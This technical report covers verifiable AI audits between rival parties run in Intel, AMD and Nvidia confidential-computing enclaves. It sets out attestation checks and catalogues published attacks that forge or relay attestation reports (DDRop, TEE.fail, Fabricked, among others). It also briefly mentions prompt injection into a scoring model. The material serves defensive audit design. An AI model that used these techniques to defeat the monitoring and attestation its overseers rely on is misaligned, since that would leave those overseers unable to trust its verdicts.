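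The upper layers are more open. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists PyTorch and vLLM, a common serving engine, as open source, and the CUDA toolkit and its matrix library as proprietary. AMD's equivalents of both are open. Switching to AMD would let inspectors read the libraries that do the arithmetic, although AMD's GPUs also depend on closed firmware. The GPU would still need a protected mode that a rival could check, unless the parties used it only for recomputation on a machine that neither side controlled.

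### What outsiders could learn about Nvidia's confidential mode

Nvidia has published overviews of its confidential-computing mode but no full specification. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how it works (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026). They ran one H100, a data-centre GPU, inside a protected virtual machine. They added logging to the open part of the driver, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

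The researchers could describe much of the start-up process. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, and the driver and GPU then agree on a set of encryption keys. The researchers also tested the barrier that blocks the host from the GPU's control registers. With the confidential mode on, they scanned more than four million addresses, and only 1,042 returned non-zero values. They could not find out what these registers do, or why the registers must stay visible, because Nvidia has not documented them.

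Data moving between the virtual machine and the GPU passes through memory that the host can read and change, so the software has to encrypt or sign it. The researchers identified six such routes. On the route that carries the driver's commands to the firmware, the software encrypted each command but not the counters that mark which command comes next. A host could use these counters to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which might partly undermine the integrity of the run. The signal that the GPU has finished wiping its memory also travels unprotected.

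The sixth route, CUDA, matters most to an audit because it carries the weights, the documents and the programs that process them. The closed software collected its encryption keys from the driver, but the researchers could not see how it used them. They could only speculate about how the route ought to work, and they rated both its secrecy and its integrity as unknown. They found no flaw in it but could not rule one out.

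Gu and colleagues also could not settle which of the GPU's security processors produces its attestation report, because a talk at an Nvidia conference contradicts the company's patents. They think this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A bigger concern for a rival is where the reference values come from. A checker compares the GPU's firmware measurements with a list that Nvidia signs, and nobody else can rebuild the firmware to confirm that the list describes harmless code.

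### Ways to shrink the trusted base

An audit needs far less software than a chatbot service. In the worked example, the model only scores each document and generates no text, so the parties can leave out features that serving engines have for many simultaneous users, such as streaming answers, handling requests of different lengths and loading extra models on demand. This slows the audit only slightly, because all 10,000 documents are available at the start and none exceeds 2,000 tokens. The program can sort them by length and process them in fixed batches.

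The parties could go further and replace both the serving engine and PyTorch with a program written for one model and small enough for an inspector to read in full. It would only need to load the weights, split the text into tokens, multiply matrices and apply a few simple functions. The program would support only one model design, and simple matrix code runs many times slower than a tuned library. On an Nvidia GPU, it would still depend on the closed driver and CUDA.

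Running the model on an ordinary server processor removes every GPU layer from the software stack but takes longer. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so 32 billion weights and 20 million tokens require about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second on this job and a server processor sustains 10 trillion, the GPU would finish in 53 minutes and the server in about 36 hours. Ten servers, each with its own copy of the model, would take under four hours, which is far too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for a monthly inspection. A model one-tenth the size would take a tenth of the time but would probably make more mistakes.

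An auditor model too big for one GPU enlarges the trusted base. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, the full confidential mode supported only one GPU per virtual machine, while another mode joined eight GPUs but left the traffic between them unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that encrypt those links too. A larger model can therefore run in protected hardware, but both sides must also trust the links and the software that coordinates them. The 64 GB model avoids this by fitting on one GPU.

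Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Researchers have done this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. With a verified kernel, inspectors would not have to trust most of Linux, but such a kernel lacks the drivers and services that a GPU job expects. Verified components are better suited to a small program on a server processor. For an audit, the output filter is the best place to start, because it is only a few lines long and limits what information the inspected party can lose. Nobody outside Nvidia can formally verify CUDA without its source code.

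### The compiler problem

After both sides have read and rebuilt the source, they still depend on the compiler. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that recognises the login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both tricks into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

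A reproducible build does not detect a sabotaged compiler. If both rivals download the same one, they will produce the same sabotaged image and their hashes will match.

David A. Wheeler developed a reply known as diverse double-compiling. Let $s$ be the compiler's source code, $A$ the suspect compiler, and $T$ an unrelated compiler for the same language. Write $C(s)$ for the file that compiler $C$ produces from $s$. The checker computes

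$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s)$$

and compares $B_2$ with $A$. The file $B_1$ will differ from $A$, because $T$ translates code in its own way, but if $T$ is honest then $B_1$ behaves as $s$ prescribes. It should therefore produce exactly the file that an honest $A$ would produce from its own source, which is $A$ itself. If $A$ carries Thompson's tricks, $B_2$ will lack them and the files will differ.

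The test works only if $A$ was built from its own source and compiling is reproducible. Reproducibility is therefore another reason to follow the six steps. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, but a match is convincing unless $T$ contains the same tricks as $A$. Each rival can choose its own $T$, perhaps one its own engineers wrote. Neither rival can apply the test to the compiler in Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, which turns programs into GPU instructions, because its source is closed.

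*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned a particular source into a particular program, so that nobody has to rebuild the program to check. The proof identifies the compiler but doesn't show that it is free of backdoors, so a backdoored compiler like Thompson's would pass.

### What an inspector could sign today

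An inspector from either side could read every line of the prompt, template, decision rule, output filter and model code, and of the inference program if it is small. With a few months and a good build team, the inspector could also rebuild the operating system, the open part of the driver and PyTorch, run the double-compiling test on the ordinary compiler, and sign a statement that the image matches its public source. Nobody could honestly certify that all this source is harmless, because it is too long to read. The inspector would have to rely for that on the many outsiders who use and study the same code.

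The manifest can list the closed layers only by hash and version number. As with the auditor model, the parties could choose versions released before anyone proposed the audit, but this would not reassure a Chinese inspector who suspects that Washington had a flaw planted in a product sold to everyone. Running the audit only on server processors would remove the GPU firmware, the closed driver and CUDA from the list, but the inspector would still have to trust an American processor and its firmware.

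## Running the job in an enclave and checking its attestation report

Once both sides have signed the job manifest, the host can start the run. In the worked example, the host is the inspected party, which owns a server with an Intel or AMD processor and one Nvidia GPU. The relying party has only a network connection to the server.

### One job from launch to verdict

The host's management software tells the processor to start a protected virtual machine from the agreed image. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. On AMD chips, a separate security processor hashes the first software as it enters encrypted memory, before any of it runs. On Intel chips, a module signed by Intel and running in a reserved area of memory does the hashing, as Oracle explains in a guide to the technology.

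This first hash covers little more than the virtual machine's firmware. Each layer then measures or checks the next before starting it, from the firmware up to the operating system's kernel and its start-up settings. Those settings can include the root of a hash tree over the whole disk image. The kernel checks every block it reads against that root and rejects any that the host has changed.

During its own start-up, the GPU checks its firmware and agrees on encryption keys with the driver. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Software in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a random challenge and receives a signed report on the state of its firmware. CUDA programs can run only after this check succeeds, but software inside the virtual machine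 enforces that rule. In the container system described in NVIDIA's *Early Access*, an attestation agent switches the GPU to its "Ready" state. The relying party can count on the rule only if the agent is part of the image that both sides read and rebuilt.

The audit program now generates two key pairs, one for receiving encrypted data and one for signing. The private keys stay in encrypted memory and are lost when the machine stops. The program asks the processor for a first report, which contains a hash of the public keys and the relying party's challenge. Anyone who checks this report knows that the keys belong to the agreed software. If the relying party or a third party hosts the machine, the inspected party must also check the report, because it is about to encrypt 10,000 confidential documents with one of those keys.

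The host then passes in the manifest, which can't be part of the measured image because it contains that image's hash. The image contains both parties' public keys, so the program can reject any manifest that they haven't both signed. The program reads the 64 GB of weights from the host's disk into protected memory, rebuilds their hash tree, and stops if the root differs from the one in the manifest. It has to hash the same copy that it passes to the GPU, because the host could supply different weights if the program read the disk a second time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a speed of about 10 GB per second over the encrypted link to the GPU, so the copy takes six or seven seconds.

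After checking the documents against their root in the same way, the program runs the auditor model, applies the decision rule and asks the processor for a final report. Intel's and AMD's reports have one 64-byte field for data that the program supplies, so the challenge and everything else must fit into a single hash of that length:

$$d = \mathrm{SHA512}(n \,\|\, k \,\|\, g \,\|\, h_{\text{manifest}} \,\|\, h_{\text{inputs}} \,\|\, v).$$

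Here $n$ is the relying party's challenge, $k$ the hash of the enclave's public keys, $g$ the hash of the GPU's report, $h_{\text{manifest}}$ the hash of the manifest, $h_{\text{inputs}}$ the root of the documents, and $v$ the verdict. The relying party has or receives all six values, so it can recompute $d$ without seeing the documents. Because the report certifies the enclave's keys through $k$, the program can sign later messages, such as the outcome of an appeal, without a new report.

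The weights do not appear in the formula. The report covers them only indirectly, because the measured program stops unless the weights match the manifest. If the inspectors who read the source code missed a flaw in that check, the enclave could run the wrong model and still produce a valid report.

### The chain from report to chip maker

The relying party checks two certificate chains, one for the processor's report and one for the GPU's. In the drawing, each key or certificate signs the one below it.

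```
Intel processor          AMD processor            Nvidia GPU

Intel root               AMD root key             Nvidia root
    |                        |                        |
Intel intermediate       AMD signing key          Nvidia intermediates
    |                        |                        |
chip's certified key     chip's own key           GPU's device key
    |                        |                        |
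attestation key              |                        |
    |                        |                        |
report                   report                   GPU report
```

Intel's chain has an extra link because the chip's certified key signs a second key, held in a small enclave written by Intel, and that second key signs the reports. AMD's processor derives its key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so a chip with old firmware can't produce a signature that belongs to a newer version. The GPU's chain depends on a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software and firmware never have access to this key.

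Nvidia also runs an online service that checks a GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. A rival state would probably prefer to run these checks on its own computers, using root certificates and reference values that it collected before the audit. It would still depend on the chip makers to learn which certificates had been revoked.

### What the hardware measures and what the program has to record

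| Fact | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Virtual firmware, kernel, start-up settings, disk image | Launch measurement, including the checks each layer makes on the next |
| Version of the processor's firmware; whether debug mode is on | Fields that the processor fills in |
| GPU firmware | GPU report |
| Weights | The program's comparison with the manifest |
| Prompt, template, threshold and other settings | Manifest hash that the program puts in the data field |
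| Documents | Root that the program recomputes and puts in the data field |
| Verdict | Value that the program puts in the data field |
| Software loaded or settings changed after launch | Nothing, unless the program records the change |

The last row is the easiest to forget. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so, as NVIDIA points out, it does not slow down individual requests. But this also means that a program can change after the hardware has measured it. Suppose the code that reads documents has a bug, and the inspected party takes control of the program by submitting a malformed document. The launch measurement would still be correct, and the hijacked program could request a report containing any verdict. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that the company's enclaves do not protect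 against.

An audit can reduce this risk more easily than a commercial service can. Its image needs no remote login or way to install software, and its program can accept only plain text up to a fixed length. Intel's processors also provide registers that software can extend while it runs. To record an event $x$, the program replaces the register's value $r$ with $H(r \,\|\, x)$. Nobody can remove an entry, so a program that logs each file before opening it leaves a record of the file that attacked it. SEV-SNP has no such registers of its own, so an audit program on AMD would have to put its log in the data field, where a hijacked program could replace it.

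### What the relying party has to check

| Check, in order | What a missed check lets through |
|---|---|
| 1. Both certificate chains end at root certificates that the relying party obtained beforehand | A report that the host signed with certificates of its own making |
| 2. The chip makers have not revoked any certificate in the chains | A report signed with a key that the maker knows someone has stolen |
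| 3. The signatures on both reports are valid | A report that someone edited after signing |
| 4. The processor's firmware is at least as new as the manifest requires | Old firmware with a published security hole |
| 5. Debug mode is off, and the GPU is in its full confidential mode | A host that reads or changes protected memory while the measurement still matches |
| 6. Every part of the launch measurement equals the value from the relying party's own build | A different program, kernel or disk image |
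| 7. The GPU's firmware measurements match the agreed reference list | Outdated or altered GPU firmware |
| 8. The GPU report answers a challenge from this run, and the data field contains its hash | An old GPU report, or one from a GPU that did no work in this run |
| 9. The data field contains the relying party's own challenge | The report from an earlier audit that came out clean |
| 10. It contains the hash of the signed manifest | The agreed program with another prompt, threshold or set of weights |
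| 11. It contains the root of the committed documents | A harmless set of documents |
| 12. It contains the verdict that arrived | A bit that the host flipped on its way out |
| 13. It contains the hash of the enclave's public keys | Later messages that the host signed with a key of its own |

The GPU needs a separate line in check 5 because Nvidia also supplies a mode for software developers. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode keeps the encryption but enables performance counters, which Nvidia otherwise disables because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

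Check 6 is easy to get wrong on Intel hardware, which splits the measurement across five registers. The first covers only the virtual firmware, which may be the same in thousands of unrelated machines, so a relying party that checked only that register would accept any kernel and any disk image.

A single hash comparison settles checks 9 to 13, but the relying party must build the hash from its own copies of the challenge, the manifest and the document root. If its software instead takes those values from the host's message, the comparison will pass whatever values the host sends. Such mistakes are plausible because even friendly users often have trouble checking reports. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

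Even if all thirteen checks pass, the signing key may have been stolen without the maker's knowledge, or the report may come from a genuine machine elsewhere. The host could also have run the same job before, unless something counts the runs.

### Two published designs

*Attestable Audits*, from four researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes the published benchmark protocol most similar to the procedure above. It also begins with a report covering the image and a fresh public key. The model's owner and the auditor then use that key to encrypt the weights and the test files. The test code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave, so that a malicious model or test can't alter the program that does the hashing. The enclave then publishes one score, with a report that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.

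The design also lets an enclave compress a large model before the test and certify that the small version came from it. After the test, a user can receive answers with a report stating that they came from a model with a certain test score. The published protocol leaves out protection against replayed messages, which the researchers say a real implementation would need.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. The model was compressed to 4 bits per weight and tested on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a test of general knowledge it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The researchers attribute the difference to the compression and a shorter context. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

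At 1.84 tokens per second, the 20 million tokens in the worked example would take about four months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because models read text faster than they write it and the prototype used only four processor cores. In the paper's introduction, the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the detailed results give \$5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and \$0.12 on the GPU, a factor of 48. The 21.7 figure matches the comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave.

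The Cambridge researchers also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which report to believe. They warn that this makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the data. That risk mostly disappears when the inspected party hosts all the machines, since it already has the documents. The parties could then require matching verdicts from an Intel and an AMD machine, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

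*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants want proof that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, and the agency wants to keep both secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, rules, prompt and software in a transparency log before the evaluations begin. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing the output, a timestamp and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's full input. The enclave creates the signing key for that session, and the processor's report certifies it.

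The timestamp comes from an outside authority and covers a case that a challenge cannot. An applicant who appeals months later was not there to send a random number when the job ran, but can still see from the timestamp that the result existed before the dispute.

Bicakci uses the "cleaned text" to defend against planted instructions. Software converts each proposal to its visible text, removes invisible characters and metadata, looks for phrases such as "assign maximum score", and records its findings in the bundle. This would suit the worked example, where the inspected party writes the documents, but Bicakci runs the cleaning outside the enclave, on the agency's own computers. Only someone who has the original file and repeats the conversion can tell whether the software dropped a paragraph. When the parties are rivals, the cleaning code should therefore be part of the measured image.

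Bicakci lists five checks for anyone holding the bundle, covering the signature chain, the measurement, the output, the original file and the timestamp. None covers debug mode, firmware versions or a GPU. He sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would rather have a regulator or another independent body do it. A manifest signed by both rivals avoids the problem. The design is only a proposal, and its overhead has not been measured.

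### What the protection costs

The newest measurements are much better than the Cambridge prototype's, because GPUs now have protected modes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by staff of the company Confidential.ai (August 2026), compares runs on the same server with protection on and off. With well-configured software, the performance loss was under 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and 3% on eight. Common serving software with default settings lost 30 to 40%. The benchmark leaves out start-up and attestation time.

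Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On one GPU, most of the slowdown comes from submitting work. Each piece of work the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer, because the command travels through an encrypted channel. In a test program that submitted 181 pieces for each token it generated, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all 181 pieces as one unit, protection made each step only 4% longer.

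| Measurement | Hardware | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% of throughput when tuned, 30–40% with default software |
| NVIDIA's own test | B300, eight-GPU system | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations of load and document length in its own table reach 98%, and the average loss is 3.9%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured throughput losses of 13 to 27% on two Blackwell systems, even though matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. They attribute the losses to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU. The Confidential.ai benchmark gives much the same explanation, so the gap between the two results may come mostly from software settings. On the older H100, *Benchmarking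 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21 to 30% longer.

An audit on one GPU should fall near the low end. The program can process the 10,000 documents in 1,250 batches of eight. If each batch needs 1,000 submissions, the extra 12 microseconds per submission add up to 15 seconds, or half a percent of a job that takes about 53 minutes. Even a 40% loss of speed would stretch the job only to about an hour and a half, which hardly matters for a monthly inspection. Speed is therefore a weak reason for rivals to avoid enclaves, and they should be more concerned about whether the reports are trustworthy.

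### Auditor models that need many GPUs

A larger auditor model has to run on several GPUs, each of which produces its own report. According to Nvidia, attestation in the eight-GPU mode of its older Hopper systems also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs. Blackwell keeps the limit of eight GPUs per virtual machine. The manifest would have to state how many GPUs take part, and the relying party would have to check that every report carries a different chip identity, because otherwise one genuine GPU could supply several of the reports.

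An eight-GPU B200 server has about 1.46 TB of usable memory (183 GB per GPU), enough for a model of roughly 700 billion parameters at 16 bits, before any allowance for working memory. The overhead may be higher than the benchmark's 3%, because that figure comes from a service that writes long answers. Encrypted traffic between GPUs slows reading a prompt much more than writing an answer, and an audit that reads 2,000 tokens to produce a single YES or NO is nearly all reading.

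Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack-scale successor to Blackwell, removes the eight-GPU limit. NVIDIA describes it as one security domain with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. This would let a model of several trillion parameters run without sending unprotected data between servers. The relying party would then need sound evidence about all 108 chips and the switches, and evidence that they belong to the same rack. In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, said this work was unfinished. The open problems they listed include inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and binding separate parts into one system so that nobody can substitute a part or relay its report from elsewhere.

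In October 2026 Nvidia added a mode called Confidential Bare Metal, which runs the customer's software directly on a dedicated server instead of in a virtual machine. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch to 21 October and says the mode is intended for developers of frontier models who rent servers in other companies' data centres. Nvidia explains on its product page that these customers "operate and verify the environment themselves", while the data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary.

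That arrangement protects an AI company from whoever hosts its servers. In an audit between rivals, however, the company may be the party being inspected, and the new mode would give it control of the operating system. The relying party would benefit only if it received the attestation reports itself and the server ran an image that both sides had agreed on, with no way to log in. Nvidia does not specify on the product page what those reports contain for a bare-metal server. Until it does, a protected virtual machine is the better choice for an audit that fits on eight GPUs.

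## Judging whether an attestation report could be forged

A report can pass all thirteen checks even though the agreed program never ran. A good forgery has the expected contents and a valid signature, so the relying party can't detect it by examining the report. The relying party has to consider which attacks researchers have already demonstrated on that hardware, what those attacks required, and whether this host could have carried them out.

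In the worked example, the host is the inspected party and wants a clean verdict. Published attacks suggest four ways it could get one without running the auditor honestly. It could steal a key that signs reports, make the processor record a false measurement, subvert the chip maker's firmware or microcode (low-level processor instructions that the maker can update), or pass off a genuine report from one machine as evidence about another.

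### Why server memory lacks freshness

The cheapest attacks exploit one design decision. An enclave's data leaves the processor whenever it goes to main memory, which sits on removable modules, and the processor encrypts it on the way out. On Intel and AMD servers the ciphertext of a 16-byte block is

$$C = E_K(a, P),$$

where $P$ is the data, $a$ its physical address and $K$ a key that stays inside the processor. Nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice, and someone watching the memory can recognise it without being able to decrypt it. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. The processor also can't distinguish the latest ciphertext from an old one, because both decrypt to valid data. Server memory therefore lacks freshness.

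Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had a stronger design. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), their encryption mixed in a value $c$ that changed on every write, so that $C = E_K(a, c, P)$. If the processor stores these values in main memory, an attacker could restore an old value together with the old data, so the processor has to protect them with a tree of further values whose root stays on the chip. If each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code, one terabyte of memory needs 256 GB for them. If each node of the tree covers eight below it, the tree is about twelve levels deep, and some reads and writes then require several more memory accesses.

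Server customers wanted large memories, and the simpler design raised protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, and told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption engine in current chips. The servers that a rival could use for an audit today will therefore keep this weakness for as long as they run.

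Newer Intel chips have an optional cryptographic integrity mode that stores a 28-bit authentication code with each block of memory. It can catch data that an attacker has altered, but not an old block that the attacker puts back with its old code, because the two still match.

### Stolen signing keys

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all published in 2025, use an interposer between the processor and a memory module. WireTap's interposer only reads memory traffic. By recognising repeated ciphertexts, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University could recover an Intel server's attestation keys. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost at about \$1,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory traffic. Intel acknowledges that it gives an attacker read and write access to protected memory, and that this can expose attestation keys.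 KU Leuven puts the cost of the board at under 50 euros.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that the weaknesses did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD published their responses to TEE.fail, an attack in which the WireTap team extended its work to DDR5.

Earlier estimates had put the price of such a setup at around \$170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under \$1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel knew of no problems with its firmware. With that key they could sign reports for programs running outside any enclave.

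An inspected party with such a key would not have to run the auditor model at all. The report's data field is a hash of values that the host knows or can choose, so the host could enter "clean" as the verdict, compute the hash and sign the report. Each chip has its own key, but as Keysight points out, a relying party can't know whether a report came from a compromised chip. Naming one chip in the manifest would stop the host from using keys taken from other machines, but this host also holds the named chip.

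On AMD, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine but did not claim to have the chip's own reporting key. The chip generation they attacked has a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone monitoring the wires. In the worked example, an equivalent attack would expose the signing key that the audit program creates at the start. The host could then sign a false outcome for an appeal, even though the processor's report would be genuine.

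*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to obtain AMD's reporting key without an interposer. The researchers used a software attack to extract the secret from which EPYC Milan server processors derive the key. Anyone who holds that secret can derive the key for any firmware version, so a relying party can't prevent this forgery by requiring the newest firmware.

### False measurements

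A host can also get the processor to sign a false report without extracting the key. Wilke's 2025 dissertation describes an attack in which brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge AMD attestation reports. Intel and AMD responded by adding checks that run when the machine starts. The Battering RAM attack behaves normally during those checks and interferes later, its researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

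*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious attack for an audit. It uses a newer interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new board runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and costs \$159 in parts. After installation, the attacker works entirely in software.

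On Intel TDX the researchers demonstrated two kinds of result, and Intel's optional mode affects them differently:

| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read another party's virtual machine, or switch it to debug mode | Yes | No |
| Give the attacker's own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one | Yes | Yes |

The optional mode would help a party that fears for its secrets on someone else's server, but not a relying party whose rival owns the server, because that rival needs only the second result. The rival can start a virtual machine with any program, assign that machine the agreed image's measurement, and obtain a genuinely signed report. Intel's four other measurement registers add little protection, since software inside the virtual machine can fill them.

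SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that no simple software patch can fix the weakness. The researchers have published the board's design and code, and their paper is on the programme of the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026.

An AMD host may be able to forge a report without opening the case. In Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *FABRICKED*, the attacker controls only the management software and the motherboard's start-up firmware, both of which AMD already treats as untrusted. AMD's security processor sets up a table in memory that keeps the host away from protected virtual machines. The host's firmware configures part of the on-chip network that carries the security processor's writes, and a malicious version can prevent the table from being set up properly. The security processor still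 reports success. The researchers forged attestation reports and switched running virtual machines to debug mode. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* gives a success rate of 100%.

AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number and issued firmware updates. In September 2026, five months after Fabricked became public, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same internal network. This attack also produces valid reports, so fixing one memory-routing error had not made the rest of the routing safe.

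### Subverted firmware and microcode

A processor accepts a microcode update only if the maker's signature on it is valid. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD's signature check used an unsuitable hash function, which let someone with administrator rights on the host create updates that the processor would accept. Altered microcode can change what an instruction does inside a protected virtual machine. For example, the researchers made the random-number instruction always return 4. An audit program relies on random numbers to create its keys. AMD distributed fixes, and its attestation reports include the microcode level, so a relying party can refuse a machine without the fix.

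Intel's TDX flaw of February 2026 was in the feature that moves a running virtual machine between servers. OpenNET's *Уязвимость, позволяющая обойти механизм защиты Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the machine's attributes could change after Intel's software had checked them, and that a host administrator could start such a move at any time. One of those attributes controls debug mode. A report obtained before the move would still look correct. An audit lasting less than an hour does not need migration, so besides installing Intel's fix, the parties can require that the attributes in the report forbid it.

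The same Intel software has had other defects. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one through which a malicious virtual machine might read the software's secrets one bit at a time. According to the assessment, even a partial leak of a cryptographic key can be enough to break it.

*StackWarp* tampers with a protected AMD virtual machine while it runs. Many processors let two threads share one core, and a host that controls one thread could disturb the program on the other. The attack recovered a private key and bypassed a password check, even on fully patched Zen 5 chips. The launch measurement would still have been correct because the tampering began after launch. AMD's attestation report records whether core sharing is on, so the manifest can require the host to switch it off.

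### Genuine reports about the wrong machine

A valid attestation may come from a GPU other than the one that did the work. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, then ran a chatbot service and a programming tool without any protection. SecurityWeek explains that keys stolen from the processor can also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing.

The attack did not compromise the GPU. A data-centre GPU keeps its memory inside the chip's package, so there is no slot for an interposer. But only the hash in the processor's report (check 8) ties the GPU's report to the job. A host that can forge the processor's report can insert the hash of a report from any genuine GPU, including one that has just answered the relying party's fresh challenge. Nvidia's engineers listed this binding problem as unfinished.

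Network connections have a similar weakness. In July 2026 researchers reported that an attacker on the network may be able to steer a client to a different machine if the client checks only that it has reached a genuine enclave running the agreed software. If a third party hosted the audit, the inspected party might encrypt its 10,000 documents for a machine that the attacker had already compromised. If the inspected party is the host, it could answer the relying party from whichever of its machines is easiest to subvert. Listing the agreed chip's identity in the manifest and comparing it with the certificate on every connection prevents a switch to another machine, but doesn't help if the agreed chip's key has leaked.

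### The published cases compared

| Case | Design weakness | What the attacker needed | Hardware affected | What the relying party would have seen | Response and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Deterministic memory encryption | Physical access; about \$1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | A valid Intel signature | Intel: out of scope; use a machine the host can't open |
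| Battering RAM, 2025 | No freshness | Physical access; under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | A machine that passed its start-up checks | Intel: out of scope, but its optional integrity mode adds protection |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Deterministic memory encryption | Physical access and control of the operating system; under \$1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | On Intel, a valid signature and "UpToDate" status | Both makers: out of scope; accept only chips in known, guarded places |
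| Secret taken from EPYC Milan, May 2026 | Flaws in the security processor and in access to the chip's fuses | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | A valid report for any firmware version | An update can't make a leaked secret safe; refuse this generation |
| Altered memory modules, in Wilke's dissertation | No integrity or freshness | Brief access to the modules | AMD SEV-SNP | A forged report with a valid signature | Checks at start-up, which Battering RAM later evaded |
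| DDRop, September 2026 | No freshness | Control of the server's software and one brief visit; \$159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent, DDR5 | On TDX, the agreed measurement with a valid signature | Both makers: outside the threat model; no simple patch |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Host firmware can misroute the security processor's writes | Control of motherboard firmware and management software | AMD Zen 5; updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | The agreed measurement with a valid signature | Firmware updates; require the new version |
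| *Mior*, September 2026 | Another routing flaw in the same network | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | A valid forged report | Require firmware that AMD lists as fixed |
| AMD microcode signatures, February 2025 | Unsuitable hash function in the signature check | Administrator rights on the host | AMD Zen processors | A correct launch measurement | Updates; require the fixed microcode level |
| Intel TDX migration, February 2026 | Attributes could change after the check | Administrator rights on the host | Intel TDX with migration | A correct report from before the move | Intel's fix; forbid migration |
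| *StackWarp* | One thread can disturb another on the same core | Control of the host | Several AMD Zen generations, including Zen 5 | A correct launch measurement | Turn off core sharing |
| Borrowed Nvidia report, part of TEE.fail | Only the processor's report ties the GPU to the job | A forged processor report and any genuine GPU | Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode | Two valid reports | Nvidia acknowledged the finding; binding in hardware is still to come |
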